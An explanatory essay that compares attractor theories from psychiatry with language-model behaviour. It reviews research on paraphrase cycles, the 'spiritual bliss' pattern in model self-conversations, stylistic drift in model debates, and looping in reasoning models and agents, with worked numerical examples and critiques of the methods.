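A dynamical system has a state and a rule that turns the present state into the next one. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. A limit cycle is a loop of states that the system passes through repeatedly. Either one is an attractor if the system approaches it from a range of starting points, called its basin, and returns to it after a small disturbance. Some fixed points are not stable in this way and so are not attractors.

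Take a system whose state is a single number x, with the rule

x(t+1) = tanh(g × x(t))

The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones into the range between −1 and 1. The constant g sets how strongly the system's present state affects its next one.

With g = 0.8, a starting value of 1 falls to 0.66, 0.49, 0.37, 0.29 and eventually 0. Every other starting value also decays to 0, the only attractor. With g = 1.5, a starting value of 0.1 grows to 0.15, 0.22, 0.32, 0.44 and finally about 0.86. All positive starting values end up there, and all negative ones end up near −0.86.

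Zero is still a fixed point when g = 1.5, but it is unstable. Near a fixed point x, each step multiplies a small disturbance by g × (1 − x²). This factor is 1.5 at 0, so disturbances grow there, and 0.39 at 0.86, where they shrink. If g is −1.5, the value changes sign at every step and the system settles into a two-step cycle between 0.86 and −0.86.

Larger disturbances show how deep an attractor is. With g = 1.1, the system settles near 0.50 or −0.50. A push of 0.7 takes it from 0.50 to −0.20, in the other basin, so it settles at −0.50. With g = 1.5, the same push takes it from 0.86 to only 0.16, and it climbs back. With g = 3, it recovers even from a push of 0.9. Attractors are usually pictured as valleys in a landscape, and here the valleys get deeper as g increases.

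### States that are too shallow or too deep

Loh, Rolls and Deco (2007), in *A Dynamical Systems Hypothesis of Schizophrenia*, simulated a network in which neurons of the same group excite each other. A half-second cue starts one group firing, and the group normally continues at about 30 spikes per second after the cue ends, which makes the network a simple model of short-term memory. Individual neurons fire partly at random, and this noise could end the sustained firing.

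Loh and colleagues then reduced the current through NMDA receptors, which carry excitatory signals, by 4.5%. The group of neurons now often stopped firing before the three-second trial ended, and a competing stimulus could more easily displace it. The researchers suggest this is why people with schizophrenia have trouble with working memory and attention. When they also reduced inhibition by 9%, the resting state became unstable as well, and groups sometimes began firing without a cue. The researchers connect this to hallucinations and delusions. Together, the reductions in excitation and inhibition made both the firing and resting states less stable rather than cancelling out.

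Obsessive-compulsive disorder is thought to involve the opposite fault. Rolls (2021), in *Attractor cortical neurodynamics, schizophrenia, and depression*, describes the hypothesis that stronger NMDA currents deepen the basins, making the network too resistant to distraction. *Functional neurological disorder, suggestion and virtual reality* gives the example of networks that link the thought of dirt to cleaning and become "too stable", so the person stays with the same thought and response for too long.

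Ralph Hoffman and Thomas McGlashan proposed a third possibility, in which the network acquires attractors it shouldn't have. They removed weak connections from a simulated network to imitate the pruning of synapses during adolescence. *A Visual Metaphor Describing Neural Dynamics in Schizophrenia* explains that a heavily pruned network tended to settle into patterns that matched none of its stored memories. In a later model of speech perception, the network worked best with less than 30% of its connections removed, recognised fewer words with 35% to 40% removed, and beyond that began to detect words nobody had spoken.

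### Evidence for the attractor theories

These simulations show that small changes in neurons could produce symptoms, but it is much less clear that they do. Ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors, can cause symptoms like those of schizophrenia in healthy people. This is evidence that the receptors matter, though it also fits theories that don't involve attractors.

Hoffman and McGlashan also compared their networks with patients who repeated distorted speech as they listened to it. According to *Hallucinations*, a review of the subject, the best match for patients who heard voices was an over-pruned network with a compensating reduction in dopamine's effect. *Excessive Attractor Instability Accounts for Semantic Priming in Schizophrenia* (2012) points out that Rolls and colleagues had not tied their theory to any particular task. It shows that an unstable network can reproduce the varied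 results of experiments on priming, in which one word affects how quickly people recognise a related one. This is encouraging, but a model that can fit varied results after the fact still has to predict new ones.

Few of the models have been tested on patient data. *Dynamical system modeling in schizophrenia* (Soydemir, Gauld and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 dynamical models, seven of which rest on simulation alone. One of the exceptions, a model fitted to brain scans, showed smaller energy gaps between attractors in patients. However, the patients included people with bipolar disorder and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, so shallow basins may not be specific to schizophrenia.

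However, the psychosis-prone people in *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* clung to their initial beliefs and behaved more as if a basin were too deep. *Neural correlates of uncertainty processing in psychosis spectrum disorder* describes a similar conflict among studies of patients, who switch too readily in some tasks and persist too long in others. Basins could be shallow in one brain region and deep in another, but researchers would then have to measure the depth in each region instead of inferring it from the symptom.

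### What to show before calling something an attractor

A language model that often returns to one subject may simply like the subject, in the sense that its training made such text probable. To call the behaviour an attractor, researchers should show:

- Convergence: conversations with clearly different openings reach the same pattern.
- Persistence: the pattern lasts as the conversation continues.
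- Return: after an interruption moves the conversation elsewhere, it goes back.

The most demanding test is whether a conversation returns to its pattern after a disturbance, since a conversation can stay in a pattern only because nothing has disturbed it. Loh and colleagues mention a suitable measure, the return probability, which is the fraction of random disturbances after which a system returns to its earlier state. For a chatbot, an experimenter could insert an unrelated question into 100 conversations and count how many resume the old pattern.

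Researchers also have to decide what to treat as the state, which was x in the example above. A language model's next reply depends on its whole context. If the whole context is the state, then strictly speaking an ordinary conversation has no fixed points or cycles, because the context gets longer with every reply and can never return to an earlier state.

One solution is to give the model only its latest text, so that this text is the state. Another is to track a summary of the conversation, such as its topic or tone, and see whether the summary settles. But a summary doesn't fully determine what comes next. Two conversations may end with equally serene messages, but if one contains an unfinished programming task, the model could still return to it. Deleting everything except the last message would show how much of the apparent stability depends on the accumulated text. The same problem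 arises with loops within one chain of reasoning.

### Repeated paraphrasing

The clearest evidence of an attractor in language models comes from repeated paraphrasing. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The model saw only the latest version each time. The texts began to alternate between two wordings, even though many others were possible. In one example, GPT-4o mini called the filibuster a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9.

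They measured this by comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier, where a score of 1 means the two are identical. On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and GPT-4o mini 0.83. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, but comparisons between all the rounds showed that odd-numbered versions resembled each other and differed from even-numbered ones, so the texts were following a cycle rather than settling at a fixed point.

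If a model always gave the same paraphrase of a given text, and a text had only finitely many paraphrases, the model would eventually have to repeat itself and would then cycle forever. This does not explain why the cycle is so short and appears so soon. Wang and colleagues point out that paraphrasing is reversible. The model must change the text, and the wording it has just replaced is a good paraphrase of the current one. They found that the return to the previous wording became easier to predict with each round. Other reversible tasks, such as translating back and forth, also produced cycles.

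If this explanation is right, a model that also sees the previous version and has to differ from both should settle into a three-step cycle. It can't reuse the wording from two rounds ago, so the nearest familiar option is the wording from three rounds ago. Wang and colleagues found this cycle when they tried it. The length of the cycle therefore depends on what the experimenter includes in the state and isn't a fixed property of the model.

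The cycles were also hard to disrupt. Wang and colleagues edited 5% of the text after every round. Substituting synonyms lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Switching randomly between four prompts did not remove the alternation, nor did switching between four models. Raising the sampling temperature made the versions differ more, but the cycle lasted until the text became nonsense.

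This is strong evidence of persistence under continual disturbance. The evidence on basins is weaker, because each sentence cycles between its own pair of wordings. Testing a thousand sentences shows that cycling is common, but not how many starting points lead to any one cycle. An experimenter could find out by starting from several very different paraphrases of the same sentence. The procedure also encouraged repetition, because Wang and colleagues kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round. Choosing among candidates at random weakened the cycles.

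### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model, Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor in conversations between two copies of the model that had no task. According to the summary in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025), the word "consciousness" came up in every conversation. Almost all of the conversations ended with the copies exchanging spiritual phrases or symbols and then falling silent. Anthropic had not intended to train the model to do this.

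Conversations without a task all begin in much the same way, so they provide little evidence of how wide the basin is. A passage of the system card, quoted by a reader on Astral Codex Ten, provides better evidence. In automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations still reached the pattern within 50 turns. Conversations can therefore reach the pattern from quite different starts, though most did not within that limit.

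The pattern may arise simply because the models cannot end the conversation. In an excerpt reprinted by Nautilus, Anthropic reports that models that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the spiritual part. Two polite assistants that have finished talking but must keep producing messages may have little to add except more gratitude. The pattern could still be an attractor in conversations that the models cannot end, but it would tell us less about how they behave when they can stop.

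*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports five 60-message conversations between copies of each of seven newer models. Four models (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) reached the spiritual phases in the first half and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not get that far. The pattern therefore appears in models from several developers, though Anthropic's models don't all share it.

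Staying there for more than 30 messages is good evidence of persistence. But every conversation opened with "Hello!" under the same prompt inviting the models to explore freely. The researchers also did not interrupt the conversations to see whether they would return there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the experiment, judged which phase each conversation had reached. Human ratings of a sample would make the comparison between models more reliable.

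The most common topic of such conversations has also changed between generations of Claude. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, which summarises Anthropic's tests with 200 conversations per model, lists it as consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and uncertainty for Claude Mythos Preview (about 50%). Training evidently affects where these conversations go, even when nobody trains for a particular ending.

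### Small biases that grow

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* offers what looks like a rival explanation. It describes a similar effect in image generators, where repeatedly copying an AI image tends to produce a caricature because each copy exaggerates a slight bias in the one before. If Claude leans slightly towards warmth and spiritual themes, each instance in a conversation could likewise return a slightly stronger version of what it received.

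This explanation is compatible with the attractor account, because it describes how a system might get to an attractor. With g = 1.5, the rule at the start of this section enlarged a small deviation at every step, from 0.1 to 0.86. But growth alone doesn't explain where the process ends. In the example, growth stops because tanh flattens out. In a conversation, it might stop because the messages can hardly become more ecstatic, or because they have shrunk to a few symbols.

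The two ideas together raise a question that experiments could answer. Let positive x stand for spiritual conversation and negative x for down-to-earth conversation, and add a small constant bias:

x(t+1) = tanh(g × x(t) + 0.05)

With g = 0.8, every starting point leads to 0.23, so there is one attractor, and feedback makes the bias more than four times as large. With g = 1.5, starting at 0 leads to 0.88, but starting at −0.5 leads to −0.83. Feedback amplifies the bias in both cases, but a conversation that starts out firmly down-to-earth stays that way only with the stronger feedback.

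An experimenter could therefore begin conversations with 20 messages of practical or gloomy talk and then remove the task. If they all drifted to bliss, that would suggest a single attractor. If many stayed practical or gloomy, there would be several attractors, and the well-known bliss attractor would just be the easiest to reach when a conversation opens with "Hello!".

The main alternative to the attractor account is that the prompt produces the pattern directly. Berg and colleagues told models to focus on their own focusing but did not mention consciousness. GPT, Claude and Gemini models then described a subjective experience in 66% to 100% of trials, often in similar language. Most of the models never gave such descriptions after a control prompt about Roman history. These results show that a model can start to write this way without a long conversation with a copy of itself, though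 not whether it experiences anything. An open-ended prompt might have a similar effect by leaving two assistants with nothing to discuss but themselves.

### Debates between different models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in conversations on assigned topics. Two copies of a model debated each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one arguing in favour and one against. Ko and Geiping converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic, which left mostly differences in style and approach. Replies from different models started close together and moved apart as the debates went on.

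To measure how far apart they ended up, Ko and Geiping calculated a basin separation score. It takes the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, and divides this by the spread of the model's own final replies around their centre. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat scores above 1 as evidence of separate basins, but the formula is equivalent to

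score = 1 + (other model's spread + squared distance between centres) / own spread

The score is therefore always at least 1. Two models whose replies were scattered identically around the same centre would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. Even a score of 4.08 would be possible with no distance between the centres if the other model's replies were about three times as spread out. The distance between the centres is the part of the score that reflects separation, so it needs to be judged on its own.

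The control experiments are more convincing. The models also moved apart when both copies were neutral participants, so the debating roles did not create the pattern. Some debates ended in similar regions when repeated with different random draws. Models therefore probably have characteristic ways of conducting a long conversation. But 20 turns is a short time to establish persistence, and Claude Opus had only 10. The main experiments also did not test whether a debate returns to its usual course after an interruption. Ko and Geiping's term, "attractor-like", is a fair description.

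They then paired different models and measured how far each moved from its usual end point towards its partner's. A value of 0 means the model did not move in that direction, and 1 means it reached its partner's end point. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. Influence was often unequal. When Claude Haiku debated Nemotron, for example, Nemotron moved 0.54 further towards Haiku than Haiku did towards Nemotron.

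The numbers are rough, because chance variation in a model's usual end point can look like movement towards its partner, but separate ratings of the replies support the finding that models do move this way. Claude Haiku comments on the conversation itself more than the other models do, and its partners started doing this more as well. On average, two models ended 24% closer together when they talked to each other than when each talked to a copy of itself. But models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to their partner's style, so a mixed debate isn't simply a compromise between two attractors. A pattern that looks stable when a model talks to itself may therefore change when it talks to a different model.

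### When a stable pattern is a fault

In Loh and colleagues' theory, a healthy person needs stable states to remember anything, and problems arise when those states are too easy or too hard to leave. Stability alone is therefore not a sign of disorder. Developers likewise want a model's trained character to be stable, and worry when it drifts.

How stable a state should be depends on its purpose. Hipólito, Mago and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pattern breaking* that whether a person's habit counts as healthy depends on largely shared norms and values. Repeated hand-washing is compulsive in most settings but sensible in an operating theatre. For a language model, the obvious standard is whether the pattern interferes with what its users or developers need.

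Paraphrase cycles fail this standard when someone wants variety. Wang and colleagues used repeated paraphrases as extra training data for a program that sorts news articles. Choosing the least predictable paraphrase each time weakened the cycles and gave an accuracy of 84.4%, compared with 83.8% when they always chose the most predictable one. The stronger cycles therefore lowered accuracy only slightly, and cycling doesn't affect someone who needs a single paraphrase.

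The bliss pattern is harder to judge. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed the finished conversations in models' contexts and then sent the models 300 harmful requests. The share of safe responses rose in every model that had room to improve, and it rose more after conversations that had reached bliss. This complicates the view that the pattern is an illness. But the conversations that reached bliss came mostly from different models than those that did not, and a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests to DeepSeek V4 Flash succeed less often. The spiritual content may therefore have contributed little to the increase in safe responses.

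A more direct test would be to give a model in this state an ordinary task, such as a programming question. If the model answers correctly and stays on the subject, the pattern is a harmless way to fill a conversation that has no task. If it responds with a blessing, or returns to expressing gratitude partway through the code, the attractor is too strong for a model used as an assistant.

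## Perseveration and reasoning that repeats itself

A language model can also get stuck while working on a problem. It may repeat the same sentence hundreds of times, or keep returning to an approach that has already failed, until it reaches its length limit. Psychiatry has several terms for repetition in people, and they imply different causes.

### Perseveration, compulsion and rumination

Perseveration is repeating a response after it has stopped being useful. In reversal learning, it shows up as choosing the old option long after the experimenter has switched the rewards. A common way to model it is to give the previous choice a bonus, s:

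score of an option = expected reward + s (only if it was the last choice)

Suppose someone has learned since the switch that the old option is worth 0.3 and the new one 0.6. If s is 0.2, adding it gives the old option a score of 0.5, and the person chooses the new one. If s is 0.5, the old option scores 0.8 and they choose it again, even though they expect less from it. Slow learning can lead to the same choices, but then the person still expects the old option to be rewarding.

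*A computational model of OCD compulsivity* defines compulsions as repetitive acts meant to relieve anxiety. Checking the stove over and over is a typical example in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). One theory holds that compulsions are habits, which would also explain why patients perseverate in reversal learning. But *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* points out that experiments on habit formation have had mixed results. The theory also doesn't explain why compulsions usually serve to avoid something bad, or why patients monitor their own actions so closely.

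*Searching for an anchor in an unpredictable world* (2020), by Isaac Fradkin and colleagues, proposes that people with OCD are too uncertain about state transitions, meaning how the world changes from one moment to the next and what their own actions do to it. Suppose someone has just checked the stove and is 90% sure that it is off. If they think it has a chance h of changing between on and off in any minute, then a minute later

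new confidence = old confidence × (1 − h) + (1 − old confidence) × h

With h at 0.1%, they are still almost 90% sure after five minutes. With h at 10%, their confidence falls to 82% after one minute and 63% after five, so the check reassures them only briefly and they have to repeat it. Washing is even worse. *Obsessive–compulsive disorder—contamination fears, features, and treatment* explains that the senses can't confirm that hands are free of germs. Someone who doesn't trust their memory of having washed them therefore can't settle the question at all.

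This theory contradicts the idea that OCD comes from a basin that is too deep. A person in a deep basin should ignore new information, but under this theory patients rely on it too much and on the past too little. *Doubting what you already know* (Fradkin, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory with a reversal learning task. Participants with more obsessive-compulsive symptoms tended to distrust past experience. According to Medical Xpress' *Distrust of past experience may underlie obsessive-compulsive symptoms*, they were also more surprised by predictable feedback and less surprised by unpredictable feedback. Habit alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

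Rumination is repetitive thinking, usually about one's own distress and its causes. It can be modelled as deliberation that never reaches its stopping point. Suppose someone wonders whether a friend is angry with them, and will stop thinking about it once they are 95% sure (odds of 19 to 1). Starting from even odds, five new pieces of evidence that each double the odds would be enough. But if an equally strong counterargument follows each one, the odds keep returning to even and the thinking continues. This differs from circular inference, which makes people too sure.

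### From repeated sentences to repeated reasoning

Repetition is one of the oldest known faults of language models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) traces its history. Researchers had noticed it by 2018, and Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2020 as "neural text degeneration". Later work linked it to repetition in the training data. The problem became less severe as models grew and developers improved their instruction-tuning examples.

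Severe looping returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Pipis and colleagues suggest this is partly because such chains include restating, backtracking and starting again. These steps are useful, but each can return a model to an earlier point in its reasoning.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke such loops, with 100 problems of each of seven types. Three types require arithmetic to hundreds of digits, such as long division. The other four require keeping track of many steps or possibilities, as in the Tower of Hanoi or puzzles about who is lying. The paper counts numerical loops, in which the model repeats a string of digits for more than 500 tokens, and statement loops, in which it repeats the same sentence or group of sentences.

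The rates below combine both kinds and show how strongly looping depends on the sampling temperature. The first two models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means that developers trained them on that larger model's output.

| Model | Temperature 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.1% | 62.0% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 66.9% | 50.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.6% | 29.3% | 10.7% |
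| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.2% | 41.2% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9% | 19.8% | 17.1% |

Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the problems with extended thinking and 6.7% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped about as often. These models ran at their developers' default settings, so the comparison with the open models is only approximate. Models also loop much more on LoopBench than on ordinary tests. At a temperature of 0.6, the distilled 7B model looped on only 6.7% of problems from a mathematics competition, and Claude on none.

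Numerical loops were common in every type of model, but statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. At a temperature of 0.6, the distilled 7B model had statement loops on 44.9% of problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model.

The rates for numerical loops may be too high. One sample problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which could count as a loop depending on how the model splits digits into tokens. Statement loops, which look most like perseveration or rumination, don't have this problem.

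### How a loop starts and why it continues

Duan and colleagues studied the internals of two of the models, mainly a distilled 14B one. They measured entropy, or how spread out the probabilities for the next token are. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1 bit, while a token with a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative have only 0.08 bits. Entropy rose and fell during normal reasoning, but dropped almost to zero when verbatim repetition began. The network's activity at a given word also became nearly identical from one cycle to the next, though this is less informative than it sounds because its input text had become nearly identical too.

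Statement loops began before the words repeated. When the researchers sorted sentences into 200 groups according to the network's activity, they found that the model started to cycle through the same few groups while it was still wording each sentence differently. Many of these sentences expressed doubt or started over, such as "Wait, maybe I misread the problem." So the model had usually reached an impasse and was retrying before it got stuck on particular words.

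Words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent just before a loop, and the network's attention to them increased. Duan and colleagues conclude that this causes the loop. But their evidence is a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal responses, and an impasse in the reasoning could cause both the hesitant words and the loop. Removing those words or reducing the attention they receive would be a better test.

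Their explanation of why loops continue also depends on attention. The network attends mostly to the beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. Once the recent tokens are all repetition, the network has little else to base its predictions on, and it assigns a higher and higher probability to more repetition. The same attention pattern occurs in normal writing, so it can help explain why a loop lasts but not why it starts.

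The paper's own intervention suggests that models can often escape the cycle, though the paper calls it nearly inescapable. After a sentence had repeated three times, the researchers inserted an instruction to conclude and give the answer. The distilled 7B model then finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 80% of cases. For numerical loops, the figure ranged from 58% to 80% across 11 models. If these loops are attractors, then one sentence is often enough to get a model out of them. The researchers did not report whether the answers were right.

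### Detecting a loop early

Since the meaning starts to repeat before the words do, it should be possible to predict a statement loop. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to give each sentence a score, x, for how much the network's activity resembles its activity during a loop. They then kept a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + x − r)

Here r is the average score in normal reasoning. The total grows only if scores stay above r, and the method raises an alarm when the total has exceeded a threshold for several sentences in a row.

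Suppose that r is 0.2, the threshold is 2, and an alarm requires the total to be above the threshold for three sentences. Scores of 0.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 give totals of 0, 0.7, 1.5, 2.4, 3.0 and 3.9, so the alarm comes at the sixth sentence. A single score of 1.5 between ordinary ones would not trigger it.

In eight models, the method detected 64% to 76% of statement loops before any verbatim repetition, with an average lead of 37 to 51 sentences. Inserting the instruction to conclude at that point raised the 7B model's completion rate from 80% to 88%.

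The method's weakness is that it wrongly flagged 24% to 34% of normal responses. Half of the test responses were loops, but loops are much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose that 5% of responses loop, and that the method catches 75% of these and wrongly flags 28% of the rest. Only about one alarm in eight would then be correct, and the other seven would cut short reasoning that was going well.

### Loops from imperfect learning

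Pipis and colleagues ask why the models reach an impasse. They tested nine open reasoning models on problems from a mathematics competition and counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in only 4%. If the smaller model had learned the larger one's behaviour perfectly, it would loop just as rarely, so its extra loops must come from errors in learning.

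Difficulty matters as well. The same student looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

They explain this with a simple proposition. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the right next step with a probability of 0.7 and restates a known fact with a probability of 0.3. Restating is easy to learn. The right step is one of five possibilities, depending on the problem, and the student can't tell which problem calls for which step. The best it can do in training is to divide the 0.7 equally:

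probability of each hard step = 0.7 / 5 = 0.14

Restating still has a probability of 0.3, which now makes it the most likely action, so greedy decoding chooses it. The student is then in the same position as before and restates the fact again. The teacher would have moved on, since 0.7 is more than 0.3. The student gets stuck only when there are three or more possible steps, because with two, each would get 0.35 and it would at least try one of them.

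Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in a small network trained to walk through a maze with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice of branch was hard to learn. With greedy decoding, the network mostly shuttled between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of attempts, whereas choosing a branch at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. When the branches were shorter, the right choice was easier to learn and the looping disappeared.

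Real models also seem to avoid hard steps in this way. On one competition problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck repeating that the letters in each pair were in alphabetical order. The researchers had OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher model each continue 50 times from just before the final loop, at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged the continuations and found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's but only one of the student's.

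### Errors that come back

A model can also loop when no step is especially hard. In another version of the maze, the training walks chose equally among the five branches and returned to the start after each wrong one. The network should have given each branch a probability of 0.2, but its probabilities were slightly off. The errors were also correlated, so the same branch tended to get the highest probability each time the network returned to the junction. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, however small the difference, so the network went down that branch an average of 11.8 times and reached the goal in only 44% of attempts.

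The network's preference must come partly from what it had learned, not only from copying its earlier choice. Its second-ranked branch also stayed the same between consecutive visits 60% of the time, although greedy decoding never chose that branch.

Changing the training walks to slightly favour unvisited branches eliminated the loops. This is strong evidence for the explanation, at least in the maze.

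In one realistic example, the student was solving a competition problem about numbers divisible by 22. It repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. When the teacher took over at the first contradiction, it found the error every time with greedy decoding. Later, the student fell into another loop while listing sums. When the teacher took over there, after thousands of words of confused reasoning, it got stuck too. The teacher's weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the context.

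Repetition also makes further repetition more likely. In the maze, the researchers replaced one training walk in a thousand with an endless loop. This had little effect on the network's early choices, but once the network had returned to the start several times, its probability of doing so again rose towards 1. Pretraining text contains some sequences like this, and a model may learn from them that text that has repeated many times usually keeps repeating.

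### Temperature as a remedy

Many developers recommend a fairly high sampling temperature for reasoning models, partly to prevent loops. The earlier example of five hard steps and one easy one shows why this helps and what it leaves unsolved:

| Temperature | Restating the fact | The right step |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

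At a temperature of 1, the student has only about a six-in-a-million chance of restating the fact ten times in a row. But it escapes the loop by trying things at random, and it takes the right step with a probability of only 0.14, compared with the teacher's 0.7. No temperature can raise the student's probability above one in six.

The maze experiments also show that raising the temperature is a good remedy for looping when the errors are small. With correlated errors, where the learned probabilities were nearly right, higher temperatures raised success to about 99%, and the walks were not longer than they should be. In a version where the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, a temperature of 1 greatly reduced looping, but the network's walks were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's, and only 72% reached the goal.

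Raising the temperature can also have side effects. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), which trained models to review stories, raising it from zero to 1 cut the loop rate from 14.5% to 4.5% but made the models' scores agree slightly less with the reference scores. On LoopBench, Phi-4-reasoning's statement loops fell from 33.4% to 9.0% as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1, while its numerical loops nearly doubled, from 19.7% to 38.9%. Too little randomness alone can't explain that increase, and Duan and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

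Sometimes the sampling program makes it impossible for a model to leave a loop. Most programs discard unlikely tokens before drawing one, often by keeping only as many of the most likely tokens as it takes to reach a total probability of 0.9. Suppose a repeated sentence has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. If the program discarded nothing, the chance of repeating the whole sentence again would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the loop would probably end soon. But with the 0.9 cutoff, the repeated token is the only one left at every position, and the loop can't end while the probabilities stay that high.

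*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested this in 11 small open models. After many repetitions, between 71% and 100% of the sentences and other short texts were locked in this way, and none were locked without discarding. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, by default applies temperature only after discarding, so raising the temperature would not free a locked model.

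Penalising repeated tokens can stop repetition loops, but a crude penalty damages normal text. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) gives an example in which a strong penalty turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". Chen and Wang had better results with a penalty that grows each time the same continuation recurs. With this penalty, only one of 1,800 structured outputs, such as lists and records, ran to the length limit, and accuracy on mathematics problems did not fall.

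### Looping in the models of late 2026

Some developers now train against loops directly. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes a small model whose loop rate fell from 15.7% partway through training to 0.4% at the end. The main change was to use looping responses as examples of what not to write. Liquid AI later used a method called Antidoom to reduce the rate in an early version of another model from 10.2% to 1.4%. *Jais 3* (November 2026) uses the same approach for all six of its models, including one with 375 billion parameters, so developers don't see looping as a problem only for small models.

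Models that work as agents can loop in their actions as well as their words. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports runaway loops in 153 of 776 attempts at a banking task, and in only one after further training. In these loops, the agent could not establish that something was absent or impossible, so it reinvestigated a question it had already settled. *DeLoop* (2026) froze agents at points where they had been looping and let them choose their next action. An untrained agent repeated the old action in 15.6% of cases, while trained agents did so in 5% to 6%.

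These rates show that training can remove most loops, as one would expect from the learning-error account. They come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other, and they don't show how often the latest Claude, GPT and Gemini models loop.

### What the psychiatric terms add

Perseveration is a fair description of much of this behaviour. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found that in many failed attempts at competition problems, models returned to reasoning they had already found to be wrong. Phi-4-reasoning is an even clearer case, because it often solved a problem and then endlessly repeated that it would now give the answer. This is why it looped more on easy problems than on hard ones.

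However, the term "perseveration" predicts little, because it covers two causes that the machine-learning accounts separate. One is that repetition makes further repetition more likely, which corresponds well to the bonus for the last choice in the model of perseveration. The other is correlated errors, where the bonus has no counterpart because the second-favourite branch kept its place without ever being chosen.

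The comparison with compulsion is bolder because the theory of transition uncertainty specifies a cause. Some behaviour of reasoning models certainly resembles checking. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites research in which models spent much of their reasoning confirming earlier results and rarely found an error. The Nemotron agents reopened settled questions, much as a patient with a checking compulsion goes back to check the stove.

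An experiment could separate this theory from the learning-error account by taking a model that keeps rechecking a result and having a reliable tool confirm that the result is correct and can't change. The checking should stop if the model rechecks because it is uncertain about its earlier work, but continue if it rechecks because the next step is too hard. A second test could instead give the model a hint about the next step. The learning-error account predicts that the hint will end the loop, while a model that is uncertain about its earlier result should still go back to it. The lower rate of looping on easy problems is only weak evidence for the learning-error account, because models should also be less uncertain about their earlier results on those problems.

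Rumination is the closest structural match to statement loops. In both, an impasse leads to another attempt, which meets an objection and produces nothing new. If the loops lack a stopping point, supplying one should help, and telling models to conclude did get most of them out of their loops. However, engineers could have thought of that instruction without knowing about rumination, and they would also want to know whether the resulting answers were good.

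A compulsive act relieves anxiety, which gives the person a reason to repeat it. Nothing in these experiments plays that role for a model, so the likeness to compulsion is incomplete. Entropy falls nearly to zero when the loop begins, but it measures only the model's uncertainty about the next token. This makes the fall a poor analogue of relief, since a model can be almost certain that its next word will be "Wait" and be no closer to solving the problem.

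## Symptom networks and self-sustaining states

In attractor theories of schizophrenia, feedback between neurons keeps a pattern going, whereas in the network theory of mental disorders the feedback is between symptoms. Borsboom (2017), in *A network theory of mental disorders*, argues that symptoms cause one another and can therefore keep a person ill long after the event that started the illness. The theory does not specify what physically connects the symptoms, so researchers can ask whether a language model contains anything similar.

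### Symptoms that cause one another

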